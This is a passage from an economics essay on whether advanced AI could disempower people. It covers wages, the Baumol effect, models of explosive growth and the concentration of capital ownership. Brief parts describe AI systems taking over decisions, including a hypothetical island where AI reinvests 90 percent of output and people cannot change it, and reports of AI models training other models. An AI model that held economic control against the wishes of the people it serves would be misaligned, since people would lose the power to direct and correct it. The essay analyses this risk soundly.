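Barnett thinks better technology may keep wages up for many years, since AI would also speed up research. He expects the gains to run out eventually, because even 1 percent annual productivity growth would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$ over 30,000 years. This is a good argument that technology can't keep wages up forever, but it is almost irrelevant to the next few decades. For that period, Barnett relies on the possibility that AI workers multiply faster than people can build railroads, factories and other equipment.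 This claim is less certain, since AI could also help build them.

In January 2025, he guessed that wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. Benzell gives a 70 percent chance that the average real wage will be higher a century after AGI than it is today. Both are personal judgments rather than results from a model fitted to data. They probably differ so much because nobody knows how quickly technology will improve compared with how quickly land and equipment will become scarce.

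### Absolute disempowerment needs more than low wages

Comparative advantage is therefore a poor defense against claim 5, that necessities may become unaffordable. If AI can do every task and keeps multiplying while land or energy remains scarce, wages could realistically fall below subsistence. But people also live on other income, and Barnett himself expects most people to live comfortably on investments, welfare and charity. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) likewise predicts that wages will collapse while living standards rise sharply. It was published by Mechanize, an automation startup with an obvious interest in this prediction. The prediction is coherent, since a richer economy has more to distribute, but workers may not receive a share, as in the landlord's town, where they got nothing.

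Competition for land and energy would leave humanity as a whole unable to afford necessities, the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, only if people also lost control of the land and machines they own. If the companies bidding for these resources still had human owners, people without property or public support could go hungry. That would be a catastrophe for a large part of humanity, perhaps most of it, but the owners would prosper and still control the resources.

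Korinek and Stiglitz's Malthusian scenario explicitly assumes that people can't, or don't, assert ownership over AI systems. People gain at first from trading with the systems, but competition later prices them out of land and energy. The human population could then decline without a famine if more and more people decided they couldn't afford children.

The economics thus implies that absolute disempowerment is a serious danger for people who own little. It would extend to everyone only if those who own more lost their property too, and the wage models don't explain how that would happen. Markets have taken necessities from poor people before. Smith mentions the growing of cash crops in India in the late 1800s, which some historians think worsened a famine that killed millions. He thinks governments are unlikely to let AI owners starve everyone else, and he favors limits on the land and energy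 that data centers can use.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a different safeguard. People already own much of the world's scarce land, so a law could forbid them to sell it to AI systems and guarantee them a permanent supply of energy. Without such a law, they might sell, because AI systems could outbid any human buyer. A family that sold its farm would be rich for a while but would then have to buy food at rising prices.

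## Can tasks that stay human keep labor's income high?

In the landlord's town, the landowner received all the income because land was the only thing nobody could make more of. If an essential task always needed a person, human work would be scarce instead, and workers would receive the income. As other goods got cheaper, people would spend a growing share of their money on the work that machines couldn't do. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it is the most serious economic reason to doubt claim 1, that labor's share falls toward zero.

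### Bread and lessons

Baumol (1967) wrote in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* that labor is "an end in itself" in live music and teaching, whereas someone who buys an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how much work went into it. A half-hour piece for five horn players, for example, takes two and a half hours of work to perform, and he observed that audiences would object to any attempt to speed it up. Manufacturers can therefore keep reducing the labor they use in a way that orchestras and schools mostly can't.

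His model has two sectors, and labor is the only input. Output per hour grows steadily in one sector and stays constant in the other. Both sectors pay the same wage because workers can move between them.

In an imaginary village of 110 workers, each worker can bake one loaf or give one lesson in an hour. The villagers want equal numbers of loaves and lessons and have no use for extras of either. At first, 55 people bake and 55 teach. Then bakers become more productive, while teachers' productivity stays the same.

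| Loaves per baker per hour | Bakers | Teachers | Loaves and lessons per hour (of each) | Share of spending on lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 109 | 109 | 99% |
| No limit | 0 | 110 | 110 | 100% |

When baking becomes ten times as productive, ten elevenths of the workers end up teaching, and output rises by a factor of about 1.8. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9 percent. Output can never exceed twice its original level, because even if baking needed no workers, 110 people could give only 110 lessons an hour.

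Teachers gain a lot from this, even though they have not become any better at teaching. A baker who now makes ten loaves an hour instead of one earns the same as a teacher only if a lesson costs as much as ten loaves. An hour's pay used to buy half a loaf and half a lesson, and now it buys 0.91 of each.

Baumol also derived what happens to growth if people insist on keeping the two outputs in proportion. When baking improves at a rate $r$ and the village starts with equal numbers of bakers and teachers, output grows at

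$$g = \frac{r}{1+e^{rt}}$$

after $t$ years. At 2 percent a year, growth starts at 1 percent and falls to 0.18 percent after 115 years, by which time a baker makes ten times as many loaves.

This result depends heavily on the village's fixed proportions. If the villagers instead always spent half their income on lessons, they would take fewer lessons for each loaf as lessons became more expensive, and nobody would change jobs. Baumol expected some services to almost disappear in this way.

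### How more machines can raise labor's share

Workers receive all the income in Baumol's model because it has no machines. Suppose the village still has its original bakers but gets automatic ovens that bake 60 loaves an hour. Then 85 people teach, 25 people bake the other 25 loaves, and the village gets 85 loaves and 85 lessons. A loaf still costs as much as a lesson, because a person must still be paid to bake the last one. The owners of the ovens therefore receive 35 percent of the income and the workers 65 percent.

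If the owners now install enough ovens to bake 200 loaves an hour, there is more bread than anyone wants, and competition drives its price to zero. Everyone teaches, and workers receive all of the village's income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell gives a similar example in which the owners of a desert's oases keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp. They have far more water to sell but earn less from it.

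*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applies Baumol's idea to AI. In the chapter's model, machines take over more and more tasks, and each newly automated task moves income from workers to the owners of machines. But the tasks that machines already do keep getting cheaper, and because tasks are gross complements, their share of spending falls. If the two effects roughly cancel, labor's share of income can stay high while automation advances.

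The formula from Korinek and Suh's model gives the terms of this contest. When machines can do a fraction $\Phi$ of tasks and labor is scarce, the ratio of capital income to labor income is

$$\left(\frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}\right)^{1/\sigma}\left(\frac{L}{K}\right)^{(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labor and $\sigma$ is the elasticity between tasks. More automation raises the first term and more machines lower the second. With an elasticity of 0.5, labor's share stays at exactly 50 percent if the number of machines grows as follows.

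| Tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Labor's share | Wage (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 9 | 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 81 | 50% | 25 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 50% | 2,500 |
| 100% | 9,801 | 0.01% | 1 |

The last two rows have the same number of machines. People earn 2,500 times their starting wage when one percent of tasks still require them, but just their starting wage once machines can do those tasks too. A high and stable labor share is therefore poor evidence that workers are safe, because the share would look the same until shortly before machines can do every task.

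Human tasks can keep labor's income high only if the stock of machines also grows fast enough to keep up with automation, and it may not. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models AI that improves at a task as it gathers data. In this model, even when tasks are complementary, the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect, so capital's share of income grows and production eventually depends entirely on capital.

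### Weak links in the American economy

In the American data, two effects on capital's share of income have so far nearly canceled. The share rises when machines take over new tasks and falls when they get better at tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Capital's share rose only from 35 percent to 42 percent. They estimate that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, capital's share would have fallen to almost nothing, and total factor productivity would have grown 87 percent less.

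Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links", after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

The measurement behind these results is fragile. It relies on ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each year, a step the paper itself calls "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point gap could be as small as 0.1 points. The list also includes only tasks that people were already doing decades ago, so there has been a long time to automate them. It leaves out new kinds of work, where many displaced workers went.

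Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in a model where automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. The results depend on how fast machines improve. The numbers here come from Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May, and are newer than those in their March draft. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises from 2 to 3 percent a year over several decades. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 13 percent by 2040.

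In these simulations, labor's share of income depends almost entirely on whether the last few tasks are automated. If machines eventually do everything, capital's share goes to 100 percent. Workers end up with all the income if 3 percent of tasks stay human forever. If the fraction of human tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share settles a little below 40 percent. In the slower simulation, Jones and Tonetti find that the growth paths of the three cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

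### How much would perfect office work add?

Jones has a simpler way to show the strength of weak links. Suppose AI became infinitely good at tasks that account for a fraction $s$ of the economy's costs, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only 2 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that if AI replaced all cognitive labor, and cognitive labor were half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent.

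That figure assumes an elasticity of 0.2. GDP would double with an elasticity of 0.5 and rise eightfold with 0.75, so the result depends heavily on a number that nobody knows precisely. The calculation also assumes that displaced workers stay idle, since it holds the output of the other tasks fixed. In the village, free bread doubles output because the 55 bakers become teachers, and it would add nothing if they stayed at home. Former office workers would move into building, nursing or whatever other work still needed people. Output would then rise by more than 19 percent, but the former office workers would compete with everyone already doing those jobs.

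Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes how long human weak links will last. Bayesian Investor expects AI and general-purpose robots to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, and the economy to grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Shortages of energy and other things would still hold the economy back, but few would be shortages of labor.

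The date for the robots is a guess, and people have often been too optimistic about them. The point about who benefits doesn't depend on the date. Bottlenecks can slow growth for a century without keeping labor's share of income high, because the income from a weak link goes to whoever supplies it. If electricity becomes the weak link, the owners of power stations collect the money.

### Faster coding, slower releases

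Programmers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, and weak links already seem to limit what they gain from it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

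Developers made 40 percent more commits (saved batches of code changes) with tools that complete a line as they type. The increase was 140 percent when they also used agents that work alongside them, and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. But developers with all these tools worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions meant for users. From how much the gains shrank between stages, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the value that Jones and Tonetti assume.

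Human review is a natural explanation, since people still have to check the new code, merge it and decide whether it is ready. But some of the fading may occur because AI writes long code where short code would do, or because developers use it to start small projects they never meant to release. The data also leave out most of the software companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues found another bottleneck after apps are released. More new apps are appearing in most of the app stores they examined, but total use of new apps hasn't risen. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or users just haven't found them. Either way, this bottleneck doesn't raise programmers' pay, because the limit is users' time to try new apps, and nobody earns a wage for that.

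The study doesn't address whether human bottlenecks raise pay. Jones thinks they have raised it for radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only one part of the job. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over their whole job.

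### When buyers want a person

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, including rewiring an old building and playing professional sports, but people would keep these jobs for different reasons. AI can't yet rewire the building, but the owner would hire a robot that could. Sports fans want to watch people, so a better robot wouldn't replace the players.

Work that AI can't do protects wages only until someone invents a machine that can do it. Demand for human workers could last much longer where buyers prefer a person, as they might in nursing, teaching, therapy, live music and anything people value as a sign of status. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that as people get richer, they shift their spending toward health care, entertainment and education. If machines made everything else nearly free, people might spend most of their income on work done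 by other people.

In the earlier example of an island with 100 workers, wages were 6 sacks of grain. Suppose machines now do all the farming, the harvest is 10,000 sacks, and a few owners receive all of it. The workers own nothing, so they sell the owners music lessons, massages and company. The owners would have to spend 6 percent of the harvest on these services for each worker to get 6 sacks, as before. If they spent 2 percent, each worker would get 2 sacks, and if they spent 20 percent, each would get 20, more than three times the old wage.

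So a modest taste for human company could keep wages high in a very rich economy, but keeping labor's share of income high is much harder. For labor to receive 55 percent of GDP when machines make all other goods, more than half of all spending has to go to human services. Consumer spending is about 68 percent of American GDP, so if only households bought these services, they would have to spend about 80 percent of their budgets on them.

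Workers could also sell services such as haircuts to each other. This would raise total labor income on paper but wouldn't bring in any more grain, because people who own nothing can, as a group, buy from the owners of machines only as much as those owners buy from them. How much grain workers can buy therefore depends on the tastes of the machines' owners. If one islander owned all the machines, she would have to find work she wanted done for 100 people.

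Wider ownership would help a lot, and so would taxes. Governments already pay for much of the teaching and nursing in rich countries. Baumol expected some services to survive only through donations or public money as their costs rose. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* raises the question of what can be done when poorer people can no longer afford personal services. With public funding, demand for human care could be large even if owners didn't want it. Nurses' pay would then depend on a government's ability and willingness to tax the machines.

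Baumol's own examples suggest that the preference for human work is not very strong. Hand-worked furniture, made-to-measure clothes and fine restaurants all depended on skilled labor that buyers admired. As they became more expensive, most buyers chose to do without them. Even the wealthy gave up large houses full of servants.

This history may be a poor guide to a fully automated economy. Servants became expensive because they could earn more in factories. If factories no longer hire anyone, human services won't become too expensive in this way, but the people who provide them will also lose their best leverage for higher pay.

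Preferences could change too. People who prefer a human therapist today do so partly because software has been worse, and someone who grew up with a patient AI tutor may not see the point of a human one. Baumol thought that class sizes had fairly firm limits, but he already regarded radio, television and records as close substitutes for live performance. On the other hand, computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, and people still pay to watch humans play. However, a few hundred players can entertain the whole world. Care and teaching could employ far more people, since a nurse can attend to only a few patients at once, but many buyers of these services mainly want a good result.

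Status could sustain some demand for human work, because people can't show off with things that machines can make for everyone. But status goods needn't involve labor. Trammell suggests that quadrillionaires might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach.

Thompson and colleagues point out that people may also want to do creative work for its own sake. This makes people more likely to keep doing the work, but less likely to be paid for it. Baumol predicted that amateurs would take over more of theater, cooking and woodworking. It is hard for paid actors to compete with people who would act for free.

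### Scarce workers and the power to stop production

*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't discuss the Baumol effect. The omission matters because the effect could delay claim 1 by decades or keep labor's share well above zero. If workers kept half of all income while machines did 99 percent of tasks, firms would still have to make what households wanted. The weak form of claim 2, that households command a smaller fraction of output, would then also be doubtful.

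High pay for a few human services would do much less. Suppose a nurse earns ten times what she does today in an economy a thousand times as large. She is rich, but her spending as a share of the economy is a hundredth of what it was, and her job gives her no say over what the data centers do.

Some workers would have influence beyond their spending, so two groups earning the same wage could have very different amounts of power. If only human electricians could wire data centers, they could stop construction by going on strike, and the owners would have to listen to them. A strike by musicians would deprive the owners of some entertainment, but the machines would keep running.

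Claim 3, the transfer of decisions to AI, depends most on whether the work that stays human includes making decisions. Code review does, because reviewers can reject code. But when AI nearly triples the number of commits but releases rise by only 30 percent, human reviewers are scarce. Their scarcity makes them valuable, and it also gives firms a strong financial reason to have AI do the reviewing as well.

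## Do models of explosive growth say who receives the output?

Human bottlenecks support wages but also slow growth, so without them output could grow faster than it ever has. Economists usually call growth explosive when it exceeds about 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the recent world average. At that rate an economy grows almost fourteenfold in a decade, which is enough to make everyone rich. Whether such growth would fully solve gradual disempowerment depends on who receives the output, and most models of explosive growth assume that people do.

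### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey these models and find two engines of growth. One is labor that people can build. Today a factory owner who doubles her machines soon runs out of people to run them, so rich countries depend on technology that makes each worker more productive, which improves by about 2 percent a year. If machines can do all the work, they can also build more machines. The capital stock $K$ then grows at the rate

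$$\frac{\dot K}{K} = sA - d$$

where $A$ is the yearly output of one unit of capital, $s$ is the fraction of output that goes into new machines and $d$ is the fraction of machines that wear out. If $A$ is 0.5, $s$ is 30 percent and $d$ is 10 percent, the economy grows by 5 percent a year.

This growth can be very fast, but its rate stays constant unless machines keep getting more productive (a rising $A$) as well as more numerous. If their productivity rises by 3 percent each year, growth speeds up from 5 percent to 20 percent in about 23 years and passes 30 percent after about 33.

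Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine can do all human work at some fixed cost, and wages keep rising, the machine will eventually be worth building, even if it is too expensive at first. Full automation could therefore arrive through ordinary growth, without a sudden advance in AI.

Trammell and Korinek's survey, revised in September 2025, finds that automating production would almost always raise growth dramatically and push labor's share of income toward zero. The exception is an economy where machines replace people in building machines but not in making consumer goods. If capital always accounts for one third of the cost of consumer goods and labor for the rest, then capital growing by 30 percent a year raises consumption by only 10 percent a year, and labor keeps a stable share of income. Trammell and Korinek consider this case unlikely, but it shows that machinery can grow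 much faster than consumption even when people still control it.

### Research that pays for more research

The other engine is research. In a standard equation, technology $T$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot T}{T} = c\,T^{-\beta}R^{\lambda}$$

where $R$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. A high $\beta$ means that ideas get much harder to find as technology advances. A high $\lambda$ means that extra researchers help a lot.

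With a fixed number of human researchers, growth fades because each new idea is harder to find than the last. If AI can do the research, an economy can use its output to build more researchers, and the better technology they develop raises output further. Even if production still needs people and their number stays constant, research effort rises in proportion to technology, so the growth rate is proportional to $T^{\lambda-\beta}$.

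Growth keeps accelerating if the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is above one, settles at a constant rate if it is exactly one, and fades if it is below one unless the population grows. Bloom and colleagues estimate the ratio at about one third, which suggests that automating research alone would not sustain even steady growth. Ekerdt and Wu get three fifths after allowing for a decline in the average ability of researchers. That decline would not affect AI, because a company can copy its best model. The ratio may be about five for semiconductors and appears to exceed one for software. Additional AI researchers would come from these two technologies, so the estimate for the whole economy may be too pessimistic.

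The two engines also reinforce each other. Suppose AI does all research, and production uses capital and labor with an elasticity of substitution of one. Trammell and Korinek's condition for explosive growth then becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} > \text{labor's share of income in production}$$

If the ratio is one third, growth explodes once automation cuts labor's share below a third, but if it is three fifths, the threshold is close to labor's share today. Automation that lowers labor's share therefore also brings explosive growth closer, because a larger part of the economy then consists of things that output can be used to increase.

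When the condition holds, growth in the equations becomes infinite at a particular date, which modelers call a singularity, but a real economy would run short of something before then.

### Is automating AI research enough?

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to several research sectors, where discoveries in one speed up research in others. For instance, better chips make it cheaper to run the AI that designs better software. This technological loop operates alongside an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

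In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if task automation advances quickly enough. So automating AI research could be nearly enough to make growth explosive, provided AI does all of the software research.

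Restrepo also extends his model to science and finds fast but finite growth. For example, in the research equation, if compute grows by 20 percent a year regardless of the economy's size and $\lambda/\beta$ is one third, technology growth settles at a constant rate of about 6.7 percent a year, far faster than today. A singularity requires discoveries to increase the supply of computing power fast enough to produce still more discoveries.

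The supply of AI researchers could grow very quickly once the software exists. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Growth could be very fast for a while, even if it eventually faded.

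AI can already do a lot of the work of AI research, but whether it can do the hardest parts is much less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that the largest model, Sol, carried out the later stages of training for the smallest, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic says its Claude models can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, but that no AI yet designs its own successor without human help.

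In experiments published in July 2026, AI agents handled the engineering in AI research but struggled with other critical parts. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, failed in the same ways.

AI companies have since released stronger models. But as long as AI needs people for critical parts of research, human researchers still limit how fast research can go, and the economy doesn't yet have the fully automated research that the equations assume.

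### GATE and its strange forecasts

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has combined several of these mechanisms in a model called GATE. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes how investment buys computing power and AI research, which allow AI to do more tasks. This raises output, part of which funds further investment. Epoch AI's launch announcement, also titled *GATE* (2025), reports that growth in the model during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year.

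Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the default settings, growth may exceed 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent. They then assume that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Under these less favorable assumptions, growth still reaches 12 percent by the time AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

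GATE treats tasks as complements, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Demirer and colleagues estimated a lower elasticity, 0.25, between AI's output and human effort in software. If AI labor were unlimited for half of all tasks and people moved freely into the other half, the economy's effective labor supply would rise almost sixfold with an elasticity of 0.6, but only about two and a half times with 0.25. Potlogea and Ho reply that even much stronger bottlenecks usually don't prevent a surge in growth.

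The model predicts timing poorly. In its default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. By its calculations, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

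Potlogea and Ho think it is partly true that investors are making a huge mistake, but they also mention fear of future taxes and regulation, the uncertain cost of robots, and the possibility that their model is wrong in ways investors can see. They say they can't identify the main reason. One likely contributor is that in GATE, AI can replace physical workers without anyone building robots for it to control. But the model also leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, which would make growth faster. The model is more useful for working out which assumptions produce rapid growth than for predicting when it will happen.

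### How strong are the objections?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, analyze a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth. They complain that many objections name an obstacle without estimating how much growth it would still allow. The example of natural resources shows why this complaint is a good one.

Suppose land and other fixed resources earn 5 percent of income, and machines can do everything else. Trammell and Korinek show that output then grows at

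$$g_Y = \frac{g_T}{0.05}$$

where $g_T$ is the growth rate of technology. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent a year. The fixed resources stop growth from accelerating, but only after it has become extremely fast.

If no amount of machinery can make up for a shortage of land or energy, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people learn to use resources more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this to happen soon, because natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income and sunlight could supply far more energy than people use.

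Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so beyond some point extra researchers may add almost nothing. In that case, automation would bring the economy to its maximum rate of discovery sooner without raising the maximum. Trammell and Korinek think a large AI system might coordinate research better than millions of separate human brains, but they consider the size of this effect speculative. AI research may also need data that only real economic activity can supply.

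Faster discovery could also make research less profitable. An inventor earns money only until somebody invents something better. If that happens within weeks, nobody will fund the next invention. In one model that Trammell and Korinek describe, partly automating research lowers growth for this reason.

These objections to explosive growth from research alone are serious. They are much weaker if machines also do all the production, because growth then accelerates even if technology improves at a modest, steady rate, as in the example where machines became 3 percent more productive each year.

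Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against relying much on this estimate, because it uses economic models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. The estimate also predates most of what is now known about AI agents.

### Who is the output for?

None of the conditions for explosive growth includes a term for who owns the machines or who consumes what they make. A model's assumptions about ownership and consumption are in its description of households and its budget.

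GATE has a benevolent planner, an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy. The planner's only goal is to give a representative household, which stands for everyone, the best possible consumption over time. The budget is

$$Lc + I \le Y$$

where $L$ is the number of people, $c$ is consumption per person, $I$ is all investment and $Y$ is output. People consume output now, or the planner invests it so that they can consume more later. Output can't go to anything that people don't want, because the model has nowhere else for it to go.

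Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid making arbitrary assumptions about markets. *GATE* lists the lack of wages, prices, interest rates and competing AI companies among the model's limitations. This simplification is reasonable for a study of how fast an economy could grow, but it means GATE can't be evidence about whether people would receive the output.

Other models also leave open who receives the output. Korinek and Suh's model has a single household that owns everything, and Restrepo's measure of output already includes consumers' satisfaction. Trammell and Korinek's simplest equations include no owners or consumers, only a fixed fraction of output that becomes new machines. Davidson and colleagues' economic loop requires someone to spend part of the extra output on research, but growth explodes whether a voter, a shareholder or an AI system does so.

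Some economists distinguish between groups of people. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Berg and colleagues emphasizing that people who live mostly on capital save more of their income than people who live mostly on wages. Moving income from workers to owners might therefore raise saving and speed up growth. In other models, retirees own most of the capital and are impatient to spend it, so the same shift could lower saving and slow growth. These models can show which people gain and which lose, but all the savers in them are people.

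Models of explosive growth therefore neither refute nor support claim 4, that production turns away from what people want. They don't test the claim, because they either assume that investment serves somebody's future consumption or don't specify what it serves.

### When eating less is a choice

A falling share of consumption in output looks like the natural warning sign for claim 4. But people might choose it themselves.

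Suppose machines do all the work on the island, and the islanders own them in equal shares. Each year the machines produce half their own value in grain, and 10 percent of them wear out. The island starts with 2,000 sacks' worth of machines, so its first harvest is 1,000 sacks. If the islanders save 30 percent of each harvest to build machines, the economy grows by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 5 percent a year. If they save 90 percent, it grows by 35 percent a year. With growth compounding continuously, the islanders can eat the following amounts at each saving rate.

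| Year | Sacks eaten per year, saving 30% | Sacks eaten per year, saving 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 100 |
| 5 | 899 | 575 |
| 6.5 | 969 | 973 |
| 10 | 1,154 | 3,312 |
| 20 | 1,903 | 109,663 |

The heavy savers eat only 10 percent of their output throughout, while the others eat 70 percent. But after about six and a half years the heavy savers are eating as much as the others, and after about ten they have eaten as much in total.

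Would anyone choose to save so much? In standard theory, a household that is free to choose makes its consumption grow at the rate

$$g_c = \frac{r-\delta}{\eta}$$

where $r$ is the return on saving, $\delta$ measures impatience, and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable. On the island, the return is 40 percent after wear. With $\delta$ at 5 percent and $\eta$ at 1, which means that every doubling of consumption is equally welcome, consumption grows by 35 percent a year. The household therefore saves 90 percent. If $\eta$ is 7, it chooses 5 percent growth and saves 30 percent.

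So both columns of the table could be free choices, made by people with different preferences. GATE's planner makes a similar choice when it immediately puts about a quarter of world output into AI, even though it cares only about human consumption. (These islanders can survive on 100 sacks. Real people with little to spare could not cut back so far, and those who own no machines would gain nothing by waiting.)

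On a second hypothetical island, AI systems manage the machines. They reinvest 90 percent of every harvest and hand out the rest, and the people can't change this. Every number in the last column of the table is the same. For ten years, a statistician who saw only output, investment and consumption could not tell this island from one where people had chosen to save 90 percent.

In year ten, the people on the first island decide they have saved enough. They cut their saving to 30 percent, and their consumption rises from 3,312 sacks a year to about 23,200. The people on the second island want to make the same change, but their consumption stays at 3,312 sacks a year.

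## If people own the machines, do they keep control of the economy?

The people on the second island might own every machine there. Economists reply to gradual disempowerment that income that stops going to workers goes to the people who own capital. Even if labor's share falls to zero, people as a whole can still receive everything the economy earns. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this, since they expect people under relative disempowerment to live partly on returns on capital.

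Owning something can mean having a legal claim to it, receiving income from it, or deciding what happens to it. A shopkeeper does all three. The people on the second island may have the title deeds and a tenth of the harvest, but they have no say over the other nine tenths. The simple reply covers legal claims and income, but not the power to decide. It also treats "people" as a single owner, which hides how unequal their shares are.

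### How saving by the rich used to help workers

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that because rich people save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow without strong redistribution until a war or a reckless heir interrupts it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but that AI will probably make him right about the future.

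The grain-growing island shows why he may have been wrong about the past. Suppose one islander owns 1 percent of the machines and earns 4 sacks a year from them. The other owners then save until the island has twice as many machines. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the owners' combined income falls from 400 sacks to about 312, and hers falls to 1.6. The wage rises from 6 sacks to 9.4. The owners' saving has made the workers richer, so inequality shrinks on its own.

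If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the owners' combined income doubles to 800 sacks and the wage stays at 6, so nothing slows accumulation any longer.

Piketty thought capital had been a good substitute for labor all along. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence against this for the United States. They say Piketty's only evidence was a dip in capital's share of income in Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when capital was scarce, and they give several other explanations for it.

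### Patience and unequal returns

When all income comes from capital, a family's wealth grows each year at the rate $sr$, where $r$ is its return and $s$ is the fraction of the return it saves. Suppose a rich family starts with ten times the wealth of a poorer one, and the poorer family earns 20 percent a year and saves half of that.

| The rich family | Its wealth after 30 years, as a multiple of the poorer family's |
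|---|---|
| Saves half, earns 20% | 10 |
| Saves 90%, earns 20% | 82 |
| Saves 90%, earns 25% | 253 |

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that if everyone had equally good AI investment advisers, everyone would earn the same return and the distribution of wealth would stop changing, as in the first row. Equal returns have this effect only if everyone also saves at the same rate, as the second row shows.

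Trammell and Patel also doubt that all investors will earn equal returns. Some investments have large fixed costs, which are worthwhile only for investors with enough money to spread them over. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. New companies also tend to grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them.

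Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the wealth. If a yearly bet either triples the stake or loses it, with equal odds, someone who bets everything each year will almost certainly go broke, while someone who never bets will fall behind those who bet moderately. The Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, says to bet a quarter of one's wealth each year. Trammell and Patel point out that if people have the same opportunities and save at the same rate, those who invest roughly by this rule will eventually own nearly everything.

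Great fortunes used to shrink as a share of total wealth partly because people with little money started successful companies. If AI systems start the companies instead, the founder's share goes to whoever owns the AI. Heirs have also squandered fortunes, but families can use trusts to stop them. Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or their heirs, especially the most patient among them.

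### Who owns capital now?

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. If everyone held the same mixture of assets, full automation would raise the income coefficient to about 0.75. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

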